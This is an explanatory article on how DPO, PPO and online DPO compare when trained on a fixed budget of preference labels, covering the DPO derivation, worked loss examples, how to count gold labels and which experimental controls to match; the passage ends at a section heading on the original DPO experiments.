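# Comparing DPO, PPO and online DPO under a fixed budget of human preference labels

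## How language models are trained on preference labels

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and it generates text by drawing one token at a time. Pretraining on internet text makes the model good at continuing documents, and developers then train it further to answer people. In one of the later stages, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered through ChatGPT in 2022.

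Human comparisons of model responses are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer who can afford ten thousand wants the training method that makes the best use of them. The three methods compared here share most of their mathematics but use the comparisons differently. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the developer first uses the comparisons to build an automatic scorer. Online DPO applies DPO's formula to responses that the model has just written.

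### Prompts, pairs and labels

The request is called the prompt and written $x$. In one common test, the prompt is a long Reddit post and the two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are short summaries of it. A label records only which response the annotator preferred, not why or by how much. The preferred (or "chosen") response is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To speed up labeling, about 40 contractors each ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so any method that learns from human labels has to handle labels that contradict each other fairly often.

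### The SFT policy, the reference policy and the KL penalty

Preference training normally starts from a model that can already answer questions to some extent. Developers produce this model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by contractors. The resulting model is called the SFT policy, since "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A policy $\pi$ gives each whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the product of its token probabilities. These products are tiny, so people work with their logarithms. A response of a few dozen tokens might have a log-probability of −40.

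The developer then keeps two copies of the SFT policy. One copy goes into training. The other stays frozen as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training penalises the first copy for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{average of } \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \text{ over responses } y \text{ drawn from } \pi$$

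To compute the KL, we sample responses from the trained policy, divide each one's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Identical policies have a KL of zero. A KL of 4 means that a typical response is about 55 times likelier under the trained policy than under the reference, since $e^4 \approx 55$.

Without the penalty, a policy trained against an automatic scorer soon produces text unlike anything in the scorer's training data, where the scores are unreliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as one reason for the penalty. Another is that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained without it can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

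### From labels to scores

Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes an assumption about how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

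If the first response scores 1 point higher than the second, it wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Because the formula gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it averages the preferences of people with opposite tastes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the formula as an approximation that often works well.

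A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. The developer takes a language model, usually the SFT policy, and adds a small output layer that produces one number for a prompt and response together. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the labelled pairs. If the model puts the chosen response 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the rejected response 1 point ahead, the loss is 1.31. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, because reward models overfit quickly. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this when they shuffled the pairs from their rankings into one big pile, so that each response turned up in several separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update cured it.

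In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were used in training, and 70% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other about as often. But this kind of test covers responses similar to those the reward model trained on, and the policy soon produces different ones as it trains.

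Developers train a static reward model once, before policy training. They continue training an updated reward model on labels that arrive during policy training.

### PPO with a static reward model

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy that scores well without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

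The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The score depends on a response that the policy generates by sampling discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. Ordinary gradient training therefore cannot optimize this objective directly, which is why training uses reinforcement learning.

In each round of PPO, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty from each score, in practice token by token. Suppose a response scores 2.0, has a log-probability of −40 under the current policy and −44 under the reference, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which leaves a reward of 1.6. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect. If it predicted 1.2, the response did 0.4 better than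 expected, and the update makes its tokens more likely. If the reward is lower than predicted, the update makes them less likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction (20% is common) before new responses are generated, which limits how much one lucky batch can change the policy. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next round.

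PPO here refers to a family of reinforcement learning methods that train on reward scores. The family includes GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops the value model and instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as its forecast of the reward.

The loop itself uses no human labels. InstructGPT used all its human comparisons to train the reward model, then ran PPO on 31,000 unlabelled prompts. A reward model is attractive on a tight label budget mainly because a fixed set of labels can guide training on as many new responses as the developer has the computing power to generate.

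### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective but eliminates the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Lambert derives DPO in four steps in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the textbook. To illustrate the derivation, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$.

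**Step 1: find the best policy.** Writing the KL term out and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(y)\big], \qquad g(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $g$, except that $g$ does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y g(y)$, fixes that. The sum is called the partition function, and it does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

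$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the toy case, A's 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and B's 0.8 is unchanged. Dividing by their sum, $Z$ = 1.344, gives A a probability of 0.405 and B 0.595. For a real model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write, which is too many to add up, so the formula is exact but can't yet be used for training.

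**Step 2: solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

This holds in the toy example. For A, log(0.405/0.2) is 0.705 and log $Z$ is 0.295, which add up to its reward of 1. For B, the two terms are −0.295 and 0.295, which add up to its reward of 0.

The third step is to substitute this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where the probability that one response is preferred to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Each reward is now written in terms of the policy.

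**Step 4: cancel the partition function.** Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it drops out of the gap. What remains contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, fit it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

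This is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times the log-ratio $h(y)$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta h(y)$ the implicit reward.

### The DPO loss for one pair

Here is one labelled pair with invented log-probabilities, part of the way through training.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference policy | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability, policy in training | −40 | −41 |
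| Log-ratio | +2 | −1 |

The log-ratios differ by 3. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the implicit reward gap is 0.3, the implied probability that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(0.3)$ = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. The policy has made some progress on this pair, since the two policies are identical at the start of training and every pair then has a gap of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

In the example, a reward gap of 1, which gives the 73%, requires the log-ratios to differ by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference as it fits the labels.

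Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently orders badly. The weight here is $\sigma(-0.3)$ = 0.43, down from 0.5 at the start, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. If the policy's log-probabilities at the bottom of the table were −43 for the chosen response and −44 for the rejected one, the log-ratios would be −1 and −4. The difference would still be 3 and the loss still 0.554, but the chosen response would be less likely than it was under the reference. Lambert notes that in real runs the chosen response's probability can drift down while the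 difference widens as intended.

Offline DPO applies this loss to a fixed set of labelled pairs. It needs no text generation during training, and the loss takes a few lines of code. This simplicity helps explain its popularity after 2023, as do the original paper's experiments, in which DPO did at least as well as PPO. Ideally the pairs come from the SFT policy, but often they come from a public dataset of other models' responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues partly address the mismatch by first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses, so that its outputs are closer to the data.

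DPO and PPO are worth comparing even though the algebra shows that they have the same objective, because the equivalence concerns the best possible solution, and a limited set of labels does not determine that solution. The labels cover only some responses. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy may shift during training towards, for example, much longer responses than any in the labelled set. The labels are then consistent with several policies, and different algorithms can end up at different ones.

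### Gold labels and silver labels

A gold label is one judgement of which of two responses is better, made by the source whose approval is the goal of training. A learned reward model can also compare two responses by scoring each and choosing the one with the higher score, and its judgement is called a silver label. Producing a silver label takes some computing time but no additional gold labels, and the label reflects any errors in the reward model. The label budget, $P$, is the total number of gold labels that a method may use, including any used to prepare its starting models.

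The gold source would be people in a commercial product, but most experiments use something cheaper. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when a policy trains too hard against a reward model, used a "gold-standard" reward model because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. In one of their tasks, Singhal and colleagues used a program that counts how many of 30 given words a response contains. In their chat experiments, they used GPT-4 in one setting and a strong public reward model in another.

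So a reward model can be a gold source. If the experimenter set out to maximise its score, its labels are gold by definition. Such stand-ins for people let researchers measure the true reward at any point in training. Their labels are also more consistent than people's. A word counter always labels the same comparison the same way, whereas InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

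Some cases fall between the two. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small models on labels from a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, and then had human raters compare the results. PaLM 2-L agreed with human choices on roughly 70% of pairs. Because humans judged the results, errors in PaLM 2-L's labels could count against the trained model in a way that GPT-4's errors could not if GPT-4 both labeled the training data and scored the results.

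### Online DPO and the two senses of "online"

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to responses sampled during training. At each step, the algorithm draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, gets a preference label for the pair, and takes one gradient step on the loss above. Responses sampled from the current policy are called on-policy. The policy now affects both the loss and which responses are sampled, but Guo and colleagues ignore the second effect and treat each new pair as fixed data.

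Online DPO can use labels from a reward model (silver labels) or from the gold source (gold labels). The number of labels needed favours silver. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in their model's behaviour after about 2,000 training steps, which used some 256,000 samples. A team of paid human labellers would struggle to keep up with that volume, but an AI annotator can.

The word "online" has more than one meaning in this literature. Guo and colleagues call training online when the current policy writes the responses and receives feedback on them immediately, even if that feedback comes from a reward model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), likewise lists PPO, GRPO and online DPO as online methods. Singhal and colleagues describe such methods as online with respect to the policy but usually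 not with respect to the preferences, because the policy writes new responses during training while all the gold labels were collected beforehand.

| Method | Fresh responses during training? | Fresh gold labels during training? | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | DPO loss, gold labels |
| PPO with a static reward model | Yes | No | Reward scores |
| Online DPO with silver labels, static reward model | Yes | No | DPO loss, silver labels |
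| Online DPO with gold labels | Yes | Yes | DPO loss, gold labels |

PPO with a static reward model is therefore online only in the first sense. The policy keeps generating new responses, but the reward model is not trained on any new preference labels. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scoring errors go uncorrected.

The DPO variants are similar enough that one program can run all of them. In Singhal and colleagues' algorithm, the core loop is online DPO with silver labels when a static reward model provides the labels. It becomes online DPO with gold labels when the gold source replaces the reward model, and offline DPO when the gold source labels responses written by the frozen SFT policy.

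Asking people for labels after every training step is impractical, so fresh gold labels usually arrive in rounds. In each round, researchers sample a batch of responses from the current policy, collect labels on them, and train on those labels. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues note that one can keep collecting comparisons on the latest policy and retrain the reward model each time, although most of their comparisons came from SFT policies.

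## Counting labels, and what each comparison isolates

When gold labels arrive in rounds, the label budget is the sum over all of them:

$$P = |D_0| + |D_1| + \dots + |D_T|$$

$D_0$ is the set of gold-labelled pairs that the developer has before policy training starts, $D_1$ to $D_T$ are the sets collected in later rounds, and $|D_i|$ is the number of pairs in $D_i$. Singhal and colleagues define the budget this way. Offline DPO and PPO with a static reward model use only $D_0$.

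Two teams can both report a budget of 3,000 labels when the numbers of judgements they used differ by thousands, because the formula doesn't specify which judgements belong in the sets.

### What to count

The budget should include labels used to prepare a starting model. Singhal and colleagues trained the initial reward model and the initial policy of their online runs on the same 1,600 pairs. This adds 1,600 labels to the budget, not 3,200, because the developer pays for each label once, however many models train on it. They gave the offline methods 1,600 extra labels to compensate, so the final totals are equal, but their learning curves leave out the first 1,600. On one task, they report that their method needed 100 labels to reach the same reward that online DPO with gold labels reached with 300. With the initial labels included, the figures are 1,700 and 1,900, so the saving falls from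 two thirds to about a tenth. The smaller figures are still the relevant ones for a developer who already has 1,600 labels and is deciding how many more to buy.

The same problem appears in *LIONs* (2024), a study of how to tune each stage of alignment training. It reports that 10,000 online samples did about as well on a chat benchmark as offline DPO with 100,000 pairs. But the online run started from a model already trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs, so the total is 20,000 and the advantage is fivefold instead of tenfold. A reward model downloaded from the internet raises the same issue on a larger scale, since it may have been trained on a hundred thousand of someone else's labels. The example answers used to train the SFT policy don't need to be counted, because they aren't preference labels and every method in the comparison normally starts from the same SFT policy.

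Labels used for tuning are easier to overlook. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) consider models that learn from a handful of examples. They argue that held-out examples used to tune a method could have been used for training, so the method can only be compared fairly with one that trains on both sets. When they removed the held-out examples and tuned by cross-validation on the training examples alone, the performance of one leading method fell by 2–10% across eight tasks.

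Researchers often tune preference experiments this way. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), for instance, selects the settings and checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) for both DPO and PPO by their win rate on held-out prompts. This can take many judgements. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained an offline baseline on up to 200,000 labels from a simulated annotator. They saved a checkpoint every 160 batches of 64 labels and kept the one with the best win rate on 1,000 test prompts. At 200,000 labels, that is about 20 checkpoints and 20,000 extra judgements, which the 200,000 doesn't include. Their new method matched the baseline with fewer than 20,000 labels, so choosing the baseline's checkpoint took about as many judgements as training the new method. Leaving out these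 judgements favours the baseline, so the reported tenfold saving is, if anything, an underestimate. If only the new method's checkpoint had been chosen this way, leaving them out would make the saving look larger than it was.

Even a few labels held back for tuning can be useful, which is a good reason to count them. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) could not tell competing image classifiers apart with a validation set a tenth the size of the training set. But *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning on realistically small validation sets still improved test results on four datasets. In *LAMP* (2026), another image study, one validation image per class was too few on one dataset, and the procedure fell back on its baseline in 19 of 20 cases. Four images per class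 brought gains of 3.3 and 4.9 percentage points with the two models tested.

A reward model can help choose checkpoints without new gold labels. For one evaluation, Singhal and colleagues chose their method's checkpoint by the score from its own updated reward model, because that score tracked the gold reward well. A developer using offline DPO can do the same by training a reward model on the same labels and using it only to pick checkpoints. The accuracy of the policy's implicit reward in ordering held-out pairs is a poor guide to which checkpoint is best. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found little correlation between that accuracy and the quality of the responses the policy writes.

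Rankings are the most ambiguous item to count, because an annotator who ranks $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which could count as one label or many. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine responses for 33,000 training prompts, which comes to between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The pairs from one ranking contain less information than the same number of separate judgements. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but about 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of the 362,880 possible orders. Errors within a ranking are also correlated. If the annotator puts a terrible response first out of nine, all eight of its pairs may be wrong.

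*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves guarantees for two ways of fitting a reward model, one that uses the whole ranking at once and one that splits it into pairs. The guarantees don't cover how to compare labeling effort. Suppose offline DPO gets about 3,000 pairs from 83 rankings of nine responses (36 pairs each), while online DPO gets 3,000 separately judged pairs. The pair counts match, but offline DPO is trained on 83 prompts and online DPO on up to 3,000. It is safest to use the same $K$ for every method and to report the number of rankings, the number of pairs and, with human annotators, the hours worked. The same applies to a gold source that scores single responses, because nine scores also make 36 pairs.

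Ties and disagreements count toward the label budget even when they are left out of the training set. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which built a preference dataset covering several media, dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on a winner. At that rate, 3,000 purchased judgements yield 2,550 usable pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO, calls this wasteful, and proposes versions of DPO that learn from ties. If several annotators vote on each pair, each vote counts as a separate label in the budget.

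Counting only the surviving pairs could also bias a comparison between offline and online methods. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become harder to tell apart. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a reward model trained on all the data predicted the human choice for 74% of pairs from early models, but only 67% of pairs from models already trained with RLHF. Online methods collect more of their labels on such close pairs, so they will probably lose more labels to ties.

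Evaluation labels can stay outside $P$ if they only measure the finished models. If a researcher also uses them to choose a checkpoint or setting, they become tuning labels. Asghari and colleagues therefore use 1,000 prompts for tuning and a separate 1,000 for the final evaluation.

### One budget, six methods

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a developer can buy 3,000 gold labels and has fixed all the settings in advance, so no labels are used for tuning. The first pairs come from a public dataset of other models' responses. The developer makes one pass over each set of pairs, with 50 pairs per update for DPO or 100 scored responses per update for PPO. Researchers call each method in such a comparison an arm, as in a medical trial.

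| Arm | Gold labels, start + during training | Source of the responses the policy trains on | Source of the labels or scores | Policy loss | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Offline DPO | 3,000 + 0 | Other models (3,000 pairs) | Gold source | DPO | 60 |
| B. PPO, static reward model | 3,000 + 0 | Current policy (60,000 responses) | Static reward model | PPO | 600 |
| C. Online DPO, silver labels | 3,000 + 0 | Current policy (30,000 pairs) | The same static reward model | DPO | 600 |
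| D. Online DPO, gold labels | 1,000 + 2,000 | Other models (1,000 pairs), then current policy (2,000 pairs) | Gold source | DPO | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| E. As D, plus silver labels | 1,000 + 2,000 | As D, plus current policy (27,000 pairs) | Gold source for 3,000 pairs, updated reward model for 27,000 | DPO | 60 + 540 = 600 |
| F. PPO, updated reward model | 1,000 + 2,000 | Other models (1,000 pairs), then current policy (58,000 responses) | Gold source for 1,000 pairs, then updated reward model | DPO, then PPO | 20 + 580 = 600 |

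In D, the developer first trains the policy on 1,000 gold pairs, then runs ten rounds, each with 200 labels on the policy's latest responses. E follows the same schedule, but the first 1,000 labels also train a reward model, and each later round updates it. Between rounds, this reward model labels thousands more pairs. F starts from the same policy and reward model as E, but its 2,000 later labels train only the reward model.

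The first three arms can share the same 3,000 labels, which removes one source of chance differences between them. Studies don't always do this. *TaP* (2025), for example, splits each preference dataset in half, trains the reward model on one half and uses the other for PPO and DPO. PPO's reward model and the DPO policy therefore learn from equal numbers of labels, but not the same labels. Arms D, E and F can't share all their labels, because their policies diverge after the first round and each needs labels on its own responses.

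### What each comparison isolates

Offline DPO (A) and online DPO with silver labels (C) use the same loss and the same gold labels, but C's policy trains on ten times as many pairs, all generated by the policy itself and labelled by the reward model. If C performs better, the reward model or the fresh sampling could be responsible. An intermediate arm, in which the reward model labels a fixed set of pairs sampled once from the starting policy, helps to separate the two explanations.

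*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared offline DPO with roughly this intermediate arm, using models that reply to therapy clients. Both versions used the same learning rate and batch size and made a single pass over the data. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a consistently higher win rate when it trained on its own samples, labelled by a reward model trained on the original dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own samples only equalled the best offline checkpoint. Some of C's advantage over A may therefore be available without sampling throughout training.

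B and C differ in the policy loss, which here includes everything that comes with it, such as PPO's value model and its limit on the size of each update. They have the same reward model, and the developer can give them the same prompts and the same number of fresh responses. PPO uses the reward model's scores, while DPO uses only their order, so DPO treats a win of 2.0 over 1.9 the same as a win of 2.0 over −3.0. Ignoring the size of the gap loses information, but it also protects the policy when the scores are in the right order but their sizes are badly wrong.

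Comparing A with D shows the effect of using most of the gold labels on the policy's own outputs during training. Neither arm has a reward model, and with one pass over the data both make 60 updates. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) made this comparison for a model that predicts protein structures, with a computed similarity score in place of human judgement. With a budget of 100 calls to the scoring program, online and offline DPO did about equally well. At 1,000 calls, online DPO reached a mean score of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The figures come from a single protein, but they show that a comparison at one value of $P$ can mislead, since a test at 100 calls alone would have missed the difference that appeared at 1,000.

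D and E have the same number of gold labels on the same schedule, and E adds silver labels. This is the cleanest test of whether a reward model helps once fresh gold labels are available, but E also trains the policy for 600 updates instead of 60. Asghari and colleagues ran a similar test with a loss closer to PPO's. The best method they found without a reward model improved somewhat on their offline baseline but fell well short of their online method with one.

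Comparing C with E is harder to interpret because both the timing of the labels and the updating of the reward model change. E's policy also trains directly on the gold pairs, unlike C's. To isolate the effect of updating, another arm could keep E's label timing but freeze the reward model after the first 1,000 labels and give the later 2,000 only to the policy. The difference between that arm and E would show the effect of updating. Comparing B with F has the same problem under PPO. Comparing E with F mainly tests the policy loss again, this time with a reward model that is updated as the policy changes, although only E's policy trains directly on the later gold pairs.

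Researchers most often compare A with B, offline DPO with ordinary PPO, and this pair differs in the most ways. B has a reward model, fresh responses, a different loss and ten times as many updates. Suppose A beats the SFT policy in 60% of comparisons, B in 66%, and C, online DPO, in 70%. Then the reward model and fresh responses added 10 points, and switching from DPO's loss to PPO's lost 4 of them. A developer who tested only A and B might wrongly conclude that PPO's loss is better than DPO's, and would choose B without learning that C is better.

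### The missing own-samples control

In the table, offline DPO trains on other models' text, while most of the pairs in D come from the policy itself. If D performs better, there are two possible explanations. Labels may improve a policy more when they are on the kind of text it already generates, regardless of when the developer collects them. Or the pairs may need to keep changing as the policy changes.

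A control run, A-own, separates these explanations. It uses offline DPO on 3,000 pairs sampled from the SFT policy before training starts. A and A-own differ in whose responses the annotators judge, while A-own and D differ in when the developer samples those responses. If A-own does as well as D, the developer can send all 3,000 pairs to annotators at once instead of stopping training ten times to wait for labels.

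Many experiments leave this control out. In most of Singhal and colleagues' tasks, the offline pairs come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They started from the small model's own samples only in a task that rewards text to which a larger model assigns a much higher probability than the small one does. On the other tasks, some of the difference between offline and online DPO may come from using other models' responses as the offline data.

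Before preference training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT policy on both responses in every pair of the dataset, so the offline pairs resembled what that policy would write. Online training, using a loss closely related to DPO's, still did better than offline training. They then tried offline pairs written by a fully trained online policy. These were of much higher quality, but training on them barely improved the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT policy worked better. So it does matter whose responses are labeled, but this did not explain the whole gap between online and offline training in these experiments. The labels came from a large preference model instead of people.

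*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still has the most informative comparison using human labels. An earlier test in the same project had favoured online data, but the online model had about 20% more data and better settings. The researchers therefore trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and equally large sets of comparisons. One set held about 44,000 comparisons of responses mostly from early models. The other combined about 15,000 from those models, 15,000 from models that wrote several responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and 15,000 from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

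In the table's terms, this compares B with a second version of B whose reward model learned from later responses. It is good evidence that labels on better models' outputs are more useful for training a reward model. It doesn't show whether DPO would benefit equally. The policy-training prompts also differed, because each version took most of them from its own set of comparisons.

For their baseline, Asghari and colleagues label only the SFT policy's own samples, so the advantage of their online methods can't come from a mismatch between the starting policy and text from another source.

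### What else to match

Runs with equal label budgets can still differ in many other ways. The most obvious difference in the table is the number of policy updates, which is 60 for A and D and 600 for the rest. The developer could close that gap by making ten passes over the same 3,000 pairs, but repetition soon does harm. Singhal and colleagues tried repetition for online DPO with 4,000 gold labels on their word-counting task.

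| Passes over each batch of gold labels | Training examples in total | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

Their own method trained on 64,000 silver-labelled pairs in this task. Repeating the gold labels to match that number would have caused the comparison run to collapse, so they used four passes instead and stated that the number of updates was not equal. A fair comparison gives each method the number of passes that suits it, and counts any gold judgements needed to find that number toward the budget.

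The amount of computation differs even more. If responses average 200 tokens, C generates 12 million tokens during training, D generates 800,000 and A generates none. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues that extra responses cost little compared with human labels, and therefore bases its analysis on a fixed number of labels. This makes sense when people do the labelling. When the gold source is a program or a small model, labels may cost less than the text they judge, in which case generating ten times as much text to save labels doesn't reduce the total cost.

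Prompts are another resource that the label budget doesn't count. C can use 30,000 different prompts, 27,000 of them without a gold label, while A is limited to the 3,000 in its dataset. The ability to train on unlabelled prompts is a real advantage of a reward model, and a developer with plenty of prompts will want to know how large it is. To test whether C still wins without the extra prompts, the experimenter can restrict it to A's 3,000 and sample ten pairs for each.

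Experimenters can also compare policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, as Tang and colleagues do instead of matching compute. This guards against mistaking longer training for better training.

Tuning effort is the hardest to equalise, because much of it happens before anyone starts keeping records. Asghari and colleagues say they developed all four of their algorithms by trial and error, but don't give the number of attempts for each. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline arm, and a single configuration for the online arm. This difference seems to make the online win more convincing, although the online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on one of the four tasks.

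If the developer in the table tried ten settings for each method and judged each setting on 200 prompts, that would take 2,000 gold labels per method, leaving only 1,000 of the 3,000 for training. Counting these labels against the budget hurts PPO most, since it has more settings to tune.

Nobody can match all of these at once, because they depend on one another. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), two versions of one algorithm completed different numbers of training iterations under a matched computing budget because their responses differed in length. Their average training time per run still differed by −5% to +17%. Fixing the number of updates instead would have let the amount of computing vary. Stopping two methods at the same KL usually means stopping them after different numbers of updates.

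Only closely related methods can be matched on nearly everything. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) fixes the prompts, the starting models, the way responses are generated, the number of labels and the amount of optimisation. This is possible because all of its arms are online DPO and differ only in which pairs are labelled and which model labels them. For methods as different as A and B, what to match depends on the question.

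| Question | Match, besides the label budget | Leave free, and report |
|---|---|---|
| Which method should a developer use when labels are expensive and computing is cheap? | Tuning effort, available prompts | Updates, generated tokens, KL |
| Which method is best when computing is also scarce? | Total computing cost, including generation and reward model training | Updates, KL |
| Do a reward model and fresh responses help? (A and C) | Loss, prompts, tuning effort | Updates, generated tokens |
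| Which policy loss is better? (B and C) | Reward model, prompts, number of fresh responses, tuning effort | KL, with results at several values |
| Does it matter when the labels arrive? (A-own and D) | Loss, prompts, updates | Generated tokens |

Requiring every method to make the same number of updates would remove the main advantage of having a reward model, so it would be a mistake for the practical question in the first row. The test in the last row does need equal numbers of updates, because otherwise a difference in training length could be mistaken for an effect of timing.

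Model size needs matching as well, and the result may hold only for that size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training algorithms on school mathematics problems, with the model family, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule fixed. The offline pairs came from the models' own attempts. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, scored 38.7% against DPO's 49.1%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led with 85.8% against 83.9%. Li trained only a small set of added weights in the 7-billion-parameter models, but a check at 3 billion parameters suggested that this did not cause the reversal. Mathematics answers are right or wrong, so the exact ranking may not carry over to human preferences. Still, even a carefully matched comparison on one small model is weak evidence about which method would use the labels best on a large one.

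## Offline DPO against PPO on the same labels

The most direct way to compare offline DPO with PPO is to train both on the same labelled pairs. In 2023, DPO did better in this test by a few points. PPO did better in two larger studies in 2024, clearly in one and by less than a point on average in the other. In another study in 2026, DPO was far ahead. Much of this disagreement comes from how well each team ran the losing method.

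### The original DPO experiments

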